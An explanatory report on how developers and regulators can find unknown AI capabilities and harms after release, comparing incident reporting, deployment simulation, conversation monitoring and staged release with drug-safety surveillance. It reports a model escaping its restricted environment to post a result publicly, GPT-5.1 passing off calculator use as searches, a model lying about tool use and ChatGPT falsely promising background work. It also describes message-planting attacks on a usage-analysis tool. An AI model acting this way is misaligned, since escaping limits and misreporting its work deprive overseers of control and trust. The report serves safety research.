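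In the first section's illustration, 100 cases of a harm among a million patients led to an average of 0.2 reports. If people reported 6% of cases, as in the median study, there would be six reports. The reporting rate for a new harm is probably lower than the studies suggest, because researchers could count only the reactions they recognised. People are less likely to recognise, and therefore to report, a harm that nobody has yet connected with the drug.

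### Looking for harm in health records

In active surveillance, a regulator searches for harm instead of waiting for someone to report it. The FDA's main tool is the Sentinel System, which analyses insurance claims and some medical records. As of April 2024, it was collecting new data on 128.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). The data include people who took a drug and had no problem, so analysts can calculate how often a harm occurs and compare similar patients on different drugs.

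Reports and records work well together because regulators can use records to investigate a problem first noticed in a report. The FDA found a published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta blocker. It then used Sentinel's records to find out how many children took beta blockers, for what conditions, and how often their blood sugar fell too low. Based on this and other evidence, the agency added a warning to the labels of beta blockers.

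So far Sentinel has been less useful for raising new questions. After trial runs in 2022, the FDA began using it routinely to look for unexpected harms from widely used new drugs. The searches mostly confirmed what clinical trials had already shown. Two searches produced statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both after a preliminary review. Perhaps these drugs had no common undiscovered harms.

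The records also lack the information needed to answer many questions. Duke-Margolis presented a review of 330 safety concerns that the FDA raised between 2016 and 2021. For 197 of them (60%), the agency had judged Sentinel's main system insufficient, often because claims lack clinical detail. A claim shows that a doctor billed for a visit, but it may not include a test result. It also can't show that someone bought several bottles of loperamide in a shop.

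A developer's logs of how people use its models are the closest AI equivalent to health records. Outsiders usually can't search these logs, which is one reason researchers have proposed a reporting system.

### A design for AI

The most detailed proposal among the recent ones is by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025). They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared 11 systems, covering drugs, vaccines, aviation, self-driving cars and cybersecurity, among other fields. Their design for AI is as follows:

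| Question | Proposal |
|---|---|
| What to report | Severe events at first, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches. Reports of lesser harms are voluntary. |
| Who reports | The main AI developers must. Users and companies that build on the models may. |
| When | No deadline for AI yet. Other fields use one day (crashes of self-driving cars) or 72 hours (cyber incidents). |
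| Who receives the reports | A central office, which passes them to the agency responsible. The public gets anonymised data. |
| Protections | Confidential or anonymous channels, and no punishment for prompt, honest reports unless the company was wilfully negligent or broke the rules deliberately. |

Gailmard and colleagues want to keep the mandatory part narrow because too many minor reports can hide the serious ones. In drug regulation, reports to the EU's database rose after new European rules in 2012, and the German study attributes most of the increase to non-serious reports from people outside the health professions.

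The protections matter because a developer would be reporting a problem with its own product, and so has more to lose than a doctor, who usually reports side effects of a product made by someone else. Aviation offers a partial solution. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects voluntary safety reports, and people who report have some immunity from penalties such as the suspension of a pilot's certificate. Similar immunity for AI companies would be harder to justify if they could escape the consequences of a disaster simply by reporting it, which is the reason for the exception for wilful negligence.

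The plan relies on existing agencies where possible. The FDA, for example, would handle a faulty AI medical device. But it is less clear who should handle a general-purpose model that helps someone plan a poisoning. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also recommended adverse event reporting. They thought existing legal powers would often be enough to act on the reports, and that the reports could show where those powers fall short.

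### What the law requires

Congress had not passed a law on AI adverse event reporting when Gailmard and colleagues wrote in 2025. The main reporting duties come from the European Union and American states.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026). Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers two to 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2, 2026.

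California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act in September 2025. As signed, it gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve an injury or death. The exception is when a model, outside a test meant to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California was still working out the details a year later. Stanford HAI lists a September 2026 paper by Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan that advises the state on carrying out the law's transparency requirements.

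New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it was set to take effect in January 2027.

These reporting duties fall on developers. They do not require a user or an independent researcher who finds a dangerous capability to tell anyone.

### Capabilities that have harmed nobody

A drug report describes a patient, a drug and something bad that happened. A person who discovers that a model can plan a poisoning, but doesn't use the plan, has no victim or incident to describe, and the discovery would not be a serious incident under the EU's definition. This is a problem for the fifth premise of the argument from drugs to AI, that watching use reveals dangers before serious harm occurs, because a system that records only harms can at best give warning after the first one.

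One remedy is to accept reports of near misses, events that could easily have caused harm but did not. The aviation system does this, and Gailmard and colleagues define adverse event reporting to include near misses. An example would be a model writing working attack code that a colleague stopped the user from running.

But people discover many capabilities without even a near miss, as Slatton did when he found that a model could play chess. Someone experimenting just as idly might discover that a model can design toxins. Stanford HAI's brief would allow reports of "unexpected behavior", which would cover such discoveries. But the term could also include every odd answer from a chatbot, so the receiving office would need a quick way to sort reports.

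An office with access to the right model could discard most mistaken reports by running the reported prompt 100 times in an afternoon. Only claims about a model's effect on people would need a trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran.

Since criminals would not use a channel for harmless discoveries, it relies on curious or public-spirited users finding the same capability, preferably first.

### Reports without a count of users

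AI reports, like drug reports, would lack a denominator because they wouldn't show how much the product is used. If reports about a model double while its use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third, assuming people are as likely to report harm as before. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would need usage figures to interpret the reports. Developers already have these figures for the models they host, so a law could require them to supply totals with their reports. Nobody has reliable totals for open-weight models.

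Disproportionality analysis could avoid the problem by comparing one model's reports with those of others, but only if the models differ. Suppose each of ten models has 1,000 reports, 20 of which mention help with fraud. Every model's ratio is 1, so none stands out, even if all ten are dangerous. This could easily happen, because competing developers often reach similar capabilities within months. The method also requires people to name the model, which victims of a crime usually can't do. Analysts could instead group reports by type of harm and follow each type over time.

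Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose a way of doing this. In an epidemic, health officials rarely know the true number of infections, but they can often tell whether a disease is rare, spreading or established. The researchers would place each type of AI incident in one of six phases:

1. No known cases
2. Rare
3. Expanding rapidly, with no effective controls
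4. Common and stable, with no effective controls
5. Common, but with controls that reduce the harm
6. Rare because the controls work

Each phase calls for a different response, from simple monitoring to mandatory reports and audits. Analysts first correct the number of incidents for late reports, growth in use and media attention, and a panel of experts then chooses the phase.

The team tried this on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report both collisions and miles driven, which provides a reliable comparison. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, had only 75 incidents involving such cars from July 2014 to February 2025, and none in 57% of the months. Abraham and colleagues concluded that a statistical model could not determine the phase from such data alone, but could help experts do so.

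Most types of AI harm have no measure of use as good as miles driven. For faked videos and voices, the researchers estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked popular deepfake software on GitHub, and gave older bookmarks less weight. A bookmark shows some interest in the software, but someone who bookmarks it may make thousands of fakes or none.

Reporting delays are another problem. The self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported, while OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT after about four months. If reports about a model took as long, they could arrive after most people had stopped using it. Phase tracking is therefore better suited to lasting types of harm, such as fraud with faked voices, than to the capabilities of one model. It also can't help with a dangerous capability that has caused no incidents, because that capability would stay in the first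 phase.

### Disclosure by outside researchers

Computer security may be a better model than drug safety for capabilities that have not yet done harm. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program commonly tells its maker privately, gives the company time to fix it and then publishes. Often a third party coordinates this process. After the Morris worm, the first large-scale attack on the internet, disrupted networks in 1988, the US government and Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre to coordinate such disclosures. Gailmard and colleagues credit the centre with helping to find and coordinate responses to thousands of flaws, and they suggest that AI safety could borrow the practice.

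Outside researchers need protection to take part, because testing whether a model will help with a crime can look like trying to commit one. A developer could close a researcher's account or sue. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, and separate protection for whistleblowers, who may know about dangers a company has kept secret.

A software company can usually repair a flaw, but an AI developer may be unable to remove a capability without also removing something useful. It can add filters or restrict access, but people may get around either. The same prompt may also work on a rival's model, so telling only one company could leave the others exposed. The time before publication may therefore be best used to prepare the likely victims, much as Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography before telling the public.

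### What a capability report should contain

A useful report would let a stranger repeat the result. The name of the model is not enough for this. Ansari points out that a system's capability can lie in its scaffolding, or in how much computing it uses to answer, as well as in the model. The report should therefore include:

- the exact version of the model, the date and the settings
- the full prompts and responses
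- any tools, scaffolding or further training, and roughly how much computing they used
- the number of attempts, including the failures
- how the finder checked the result, and what help or expertise that took
- whether other models, including older ones, can do the same
- who else knows, and whether any of it is already public

The number of attempts matters because one success in three tries is a very different danger from one in 3,000. Results from older models would help show how long people have been exposed, but they should be optional because the finder may not be able to test those models.

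The form also needs to be short, because the doctors in the Sermo survey were far more willing to fill in a 30-minute form than to write an article. Such a form might have captured the seven discoveries that doctors mentioned to DeMonaco and colleagues but had never published. An AI user could finish in less time by attaching a saved conversation.

Most reports could be made public at once because they would describe harmless capabilities, such as playing chess. A report that might help someone cause serious harm should go first to the developer and to an independent coordinator with access to relevant experts, such as biologists or cryptographers. The coordinator could repeat the test on other companies' models and warn the companies whose models have the same capability. It could also tell the responsible government agency and, where a defence is possible, the people who would have to put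 it in place.

The coordinator should not leave the decision to the developer, which may want to protect a product. A fixed deadline for publication would pressure the developer to respond. For a few discoveries, such as a simple route to a biological weapon, publishing the method could do more harm than good, even after a delay. In those cases the coordinator could announce which models have a dangerous capability but keep the method secret.

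## Searching for capabilities in usage data and by repeated testing

Reporting systems depend on someone deciding to send a report. Developers can also search for unknown behaviour themselves, either in users' conversations with their models or by testing the models repeatedly. Some of these searches can happen before release, and none of them relies on criminals to report how they used a model.

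### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer about to release a model usually has millions of conversations that people held with the previous one. In a deployment simulation, it replays some of them with the new model to see how that model would respond. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT:

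1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated system search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs. This is the forecast for the released model.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

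OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about the use of tools. It reports that the median forecast of how often a behaviour would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred in 10 of 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

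The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

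For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly so that nobody could quietly change them to fit the results. It filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and an improved set, still blind, on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

These forecasts did not beat simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, about what chance would give. Where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in nine.

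The method's most interesting find is "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. When the team later simulated GPT-5.1's release, the automated search found this behaviour without anyone having listed it, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the team found it in the simulation only after learning of it from real use. The method's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. The team attributes errors of this size mostly to differences between the simulated and the real software.

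Replayed conversations are also hard for a model to recognise as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more of the examples from each traditional test.

### What replaying misses

A simulation can find a new behaviour only if it appears often enough in the sample. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% each. A behaviour has to appear 20 times on average for the chance of seeing fewer than ten cases to be that low. With about 700,000 replies, this gives:

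**smallest rate the search can rely on finding = 20 ÷ 700,000, or about 1 in 35,000**

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

The sample may also miss dangerous capabilities because it comes from ordinary use. The simulation estimates how often a model misbehaves in such use, but a developer worried about attacks needs to know the most that the model can do for a skilled person with good scaffolding. Old conversations also reflect what people thought the old model could do. Few people give a week's work to a model that gets lost after ten minutes, so a new model that could do the work would never receive the request. The main study also left out business customers, programmers who connect to the model through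 its API, and conversations with attached files, which probably excluded some of the most capable users.

Agents are harder to test safely, because an untested model with access to real systems could cause the damage the simulation is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses. In a test on its employees' coding sessions, a third model was given one real and one simulated session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model lacked the extra material, the third chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

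### AI review of real conversations

After release, a developer can have AI models read real conversations and look for problems that nobody has listed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The reviewing models, called judges, first look for conversations where the user became frustrated, upset or discouraged. They then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change. They quote the evidence and rate the severity from 0 to 7. The system then groups similar problems so that staff can see patterns.

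ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in conversations where the user's mood worsened. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows. In another, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

Newer models found more when used as judges. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's earlier model o3, which did better than o1. A developer that keeps its logs may therefore learn something new by having a newer model review the same conversations a year later, although keeping logs longer is worse for privacy.

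Unhappy users are the wrong starting point in a search for dangerous uses, because a criminal who gets good help has no reason to complain. The judges did flag a user who wanted a more polished message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. But they noticed it only because the message described the user's own distress, which Sheahan calls a "fortunate catch". A search for dangerous capabilities could instead start from successful answers, for example by flagging any that the developer's own tests suggested the model could not produce.

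Disguised requests are easier to find if the developer groups conversations by the skill the model uses rather than by what the user claims to be doing. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose this for hospitals and call it capability-based monitoring. They imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise patients' stays, write notes on appointments and prepare discharge instructions. In each task, the model occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. Pooling the errors from all three tasks shows that the model fails when the input is too long.

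Pooling results across tasks can reveal a change that would be easy to dismiss in any one of them. Suppose three tasks normally produce two errors each a month, and one month they produce five each. A single task would have five or more errors by chance about 5% of the time, so that result alone would cause little concern. Together the tasks have 15 errors instead of six, and a total of 15 or more would happen by chance only about once in 700 months.

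Someone looking for weaknesses in other people's software might describe the work as homework in one conversation and maintenance in another, but the model uses the same skill in both. A developer could track how often the model succeeds at that skill, however users describe the task. Kellogg and colleagues' example is hypothetical and concerns errors rather than dangerous abilities.

### Having one model test another

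Developers can also generate new uses instead of waiting for people to think of them. In Automated Capability Discovery, a "scientist" model invents tasks for a "subject" model, which may be another copy of itself. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, set up the following loop:

1. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new type of task, written as a short program with instructions and a way to score the answer.
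2. It discards the proposal if it is too similar to an earlier one.
3. The subject attempts the task several times.
4. The program scores the answers, or a judge model does so if there is no single right answer. The task and its result then join the archive.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to add, multiply and subtract in sequence. About a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, the search produced 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o, including many of a kind that GPT-4o had not proposed. Like a drug library screen, the method requires no theory about what it will find, but what it can find depends on the tasks the scientist can come up with.

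Lu and colleagues asked people to check the results. They considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. To compare the automatic scoring with people's own marks, the researchers used the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. In 72.2% of cases both accepted the answer, in 17.0% only the automatic scoring did, and in 6.4% only the people did:

**F1 = 2 × 72.2 ÷ (2 × 72.2 + 17.0 + 6.4) = 0.86**

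That is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that accepted every answer would have an F1 score of 0.88. People rejected about 21.5% of the answers, and the automatic scoring accepted roughly four-fifths of those. Some of the people may have been wrong, especially on the hardest tasks, where agreement was lowest. Still, scoring this lenient would put many things the model can't do on a list of discovered capabilities.

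The newer *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) keeps the approach but requires stricter scoring. Under its instructions, the scientist must seek "surprising capabilities or failures" and write code that works out the right answer to any mathematics or programming task.

The method suits hacking best, since a program can confirm whether an attack on a practice system worked. A developer could run such a search before release, on a model without safeguards and in a sealed environment. The method is much less useful for biological weapons because no program can check whether a laboratory procedure would work. Lu and colleagues tested only single text replies, whereas a serious attacker would give the model tools and let it work for days.

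### Summaries of what people do with models

Anthropic studies its users' conversations with a tool called Clio, recently renamed Anthropic Insights. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe how it works:

1. A small model summarises each conversation, for example by what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. It drops any group with too few conversations, for example fewer than 50.
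4. A larger model writes a title and two sentences about each remaining group.
5. Another model checks these descriptions for private information.

Anthropic can analyze usage data on a large scale. It reports that one of its studies covered about 400,000 coding sessions from 235,000 people. Repeating the analysis every month could show a new use spreading.

The third step protects privacy but removes rare uses. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a particular dangerous use, a sample of 250,000 contains about 25 such conversations. If a group must contain at least 50 conversations to be kept, all 25 are removed, even if the software grouped them correctly.

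The privacy protection isn't perfect either. Annamalai and colleagues built their own copy of Clio, gave it invented medical conversations and added messages designed to make it reveal them. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when the attack appeared to work. The attack succeeded less often when the system analysed more conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026, it reported that an outside audit had failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider that outside researchers, or people they know, might plant messages.

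They want a mathematical guarantee instead, which *Urania* (2025) and *SHIP* (2026) try to provide through differential privacy. Such a system adds randomness so that its output hardly depends on any one conversation. In the simplest version, every possible output must satisfy:

**chance of the output with the conversation ≤ e^ε × chance of the output without it**

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, one conversation can raise the chance of any output by at most about 11%. This protects a patient who asks about an illness and a lone poisoner equally. A developer that wants to find severe misuse therefore needs a separate, narrower search that can identify a single conversation, with strict rules about who may read that conversation.

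### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a small group uses a model before everyone else. This reduces the number of exposures, but the developer can watch each one closely and stop if something goes wrong.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. When some employees had limited access to it that summer, it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. In one case, it was supposed to share a result only inside the company, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted the result on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

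OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also added a monitor that checks a model's whole sequence of actions, because each step could look acceptable on its own. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged the misses minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

The case is good evidence for starting with a limited release, though it comes from the company whose tests had missed the problem. It also shows that such a release can affect people outside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the result, a faster way to train a small language model, and used it in their own work. This did no harm, but a working attack could have spread the same way.

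A first stage of release without failures is only limited evidence that a model is safe. After 10,000 tasks without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If the public then gives the model ten million similar tasks a day, it could fail 3,000 times a day.

Employees also rarely try to commit crimes, so a first stage limited to them provides more evidence about accidents than about misuse. A better group would include people whose job is to attack systems, such as the trusted testers OpenAI chose for GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities.

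### Testing released models again

A released model can become more dangerous without changing, because people find better prompts and scaffolding for it. The gains that Davidson and colleagues measured in 2023 suggest that a test result can soon become too low. A developer could therefore repeat its tests on every model still in use whenever elicitation improves.

Developers already retest models that they change, as OpenAI did when it updated its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. It tested for forbidden content at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those. It tested capabilities at the highest settings to find the upper limit. Finding the upper limit is also a reason to retest an unchanged model with the best new technique, since an attacker would use it too.

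When to retest a released system remains unsettled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, lists as open questions what should trigger a new evaluation and whether retests should stop once a more powerful model is out. The report draws on 87 publications and three workshops with more than 250 participants. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, partly because a system's capabilities depend on prompts and tools.

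It would be reasonable to retest a model when, for example, someone publishes a technique that greatly improves results on any leading model, users can connect a new tool, or a similar model is found to have a dangerous capability. Kellogg and colleagues also recommend checking related models whenever one is found to have a weakness.

The cost of repeated testing depends mostly on the length of the tests. Suppose a developer has eight models in use and 200 tests for dangerous capabilities, and runs each test 100 times on each model, for a total of 160,000 attempts. At ten cents each, they would cost $16,000, which a large developer could spend every week. If the tests were long agent tasks at $10 per attempt, they would cost $1.6 million. The developer could save most of this by trying each new technique on its strongest model first.

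### What would have caught arithmetic and chess

Users discovered step-by-step prompting within weeks of GPT-3's release, and the chess skill of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on the day it came out. To find either before users did, OpenAI would have had to do so before release or almost immediately afterwards. The table assumes that OpenAI had today's tools at the time.

| Method | What it mainly raises | Step-by-step prompting | Chess |
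|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | Exposures before release | Unlikely, unless earlier users had written such dialogues | Possible, if the sample included game records and someone scored the moves |
| AI review of conversations | Recognition | Probably, soon after the first players tried it | Too late to help much |
| Automated Capability Discovery | Exposures | Only if it varied the prompts as well as the tasks | Likely, if it tried a game record |
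| Usage summaries | Recognition of common uses | Unlikely until many people used it | Unlikely |
| Staged release | Recognition and reporting | Probably, with keen users in the first group | Probably |
| Retesting | Exposures, and the chance that a capability shows | Would have confirmed it sooner | Would have shown which older models could play |

Automated Capability Discovery comes close to solving both cases but has an important gap. Lu and colleagues always had the subject model reason step by step, so their method started with the trick that the AI Dungeon players had to discover. It also varied the tasks much more than the way of asking. A scientist model would easily think of testing chess, but if it described the board in words, it would probably decide that the subject played badly, as Slatton concluded about GPT-4. A search for hidden capabilities should therefore try each important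 task in many formats, including ones that look nothing like an exam question.

Retesting would not have found either trick. But once the players had described step-by-step reasoning in July 2020, OpenAI could have repeated its arithmetic tests using it that week, a year and a half before the best-known paper appeared. If a capability is dangerous, finding it that much earlier could help prevent an accident.

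A limited release is probably the easiest way to make discoveries like these, since a few enthusiasts were enough in both cases. The developer would have to ask users to report surprising successes as well as faults.

### False alarms

Like computer predictions of new drug uses, a search for rare conversations produces mostly false alarms. If 100 of ten million conversations reveal a dangerous capability, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would return 90 real cases and about 100,000 false ones. A slower second check with the same error rates would leave 81 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, which a small team could read. This approach works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and two similar AI judges may well make the same ones.

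Practitioners also struggle to tell what users intend. Rao and colleagues list this as a gap and note that Clio can't determine the purpose behind a request. A security engineer and a burglar may ask the same question about a lock. Intent matters a great deal when deciding whether to close an account but much less when discovering what a model can do, because the engineer's conversation reveals the capability as well as the burglar's does. A developer looking for dangerous capabilities should therefore search innocent conversations too, where it may find a capability before any criminal does.

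### Developers checking themselves

With every method that uses private conversations, the developer decides what to search for, how hard to look and what to publish. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal monitoring of compliance "when there are many compliance failures". Others mentioned competitive pressure, high costs, a shortage of qualified staff and the lack of any incentive to report incidents.

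Public forecasts are a partial answer because their errors can become public. Williams and colleagues reported that their main prediction had failed, and they corrected a data error that had made their method look better. But outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's count of what happened after release.

Anthropic has gone further by letting outsiders study its usage data. In a pilot it described in August 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR chose their own questions and each analysed about 250,000 conversations. But the data excluded business customers and the API, and Anthropic reviewed every group of conversations before sharing the results. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 249,834 Claude conversations, the company first removed those that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total. Anthropic had good reasons to be careful with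 these conversations, but a researcher looking for dangerous uses would want to see them most. A government institute bound to secrecy might be able to study them.

Outsiders can also run deployment simulations without a developer's data. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed about 100,000 of these with three newer models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave less, whereas guessing would be right 50% of the time.

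Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat conversations led GPT-5.1 into calculator hacking about as often as real use did, so an auditor with early access could have discovered it independently. Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning, but in a larger comparison, hiding it from the judge raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0 times. Errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours linked to agents as for other behaviours. Most of the WildChat conversations are short, and 3% contain only a greeting.

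Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

Independent auditors can check for common faults in chatbots fairly well. To find dangerous capabilities, they would do better to use Automated Capability Discovery and repeated tests, which require access to the model but not to users' conversations.

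### Models that leave no logs

Developers have no conversations to review when people run an open-weight model on their own computers. Public chats, or logs from a company that hosts the same model, can supply some conversations, but people who want to hide a dangerous use can run the model at home.

Testing is the main alternative to searching usage data, and outside researchers can do it without the developer's help. Governments or charities could pay for regular retests of the most widely downloaded models, since the original developer may have lost interest in them.

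Because a developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, it should do its most thorough search beforehand, including the fine-tuning it expects an attacker to try. It could also offer the model through its own service for several months first, so that it can review conversations and still withdraw the model if it finds something dangerous.
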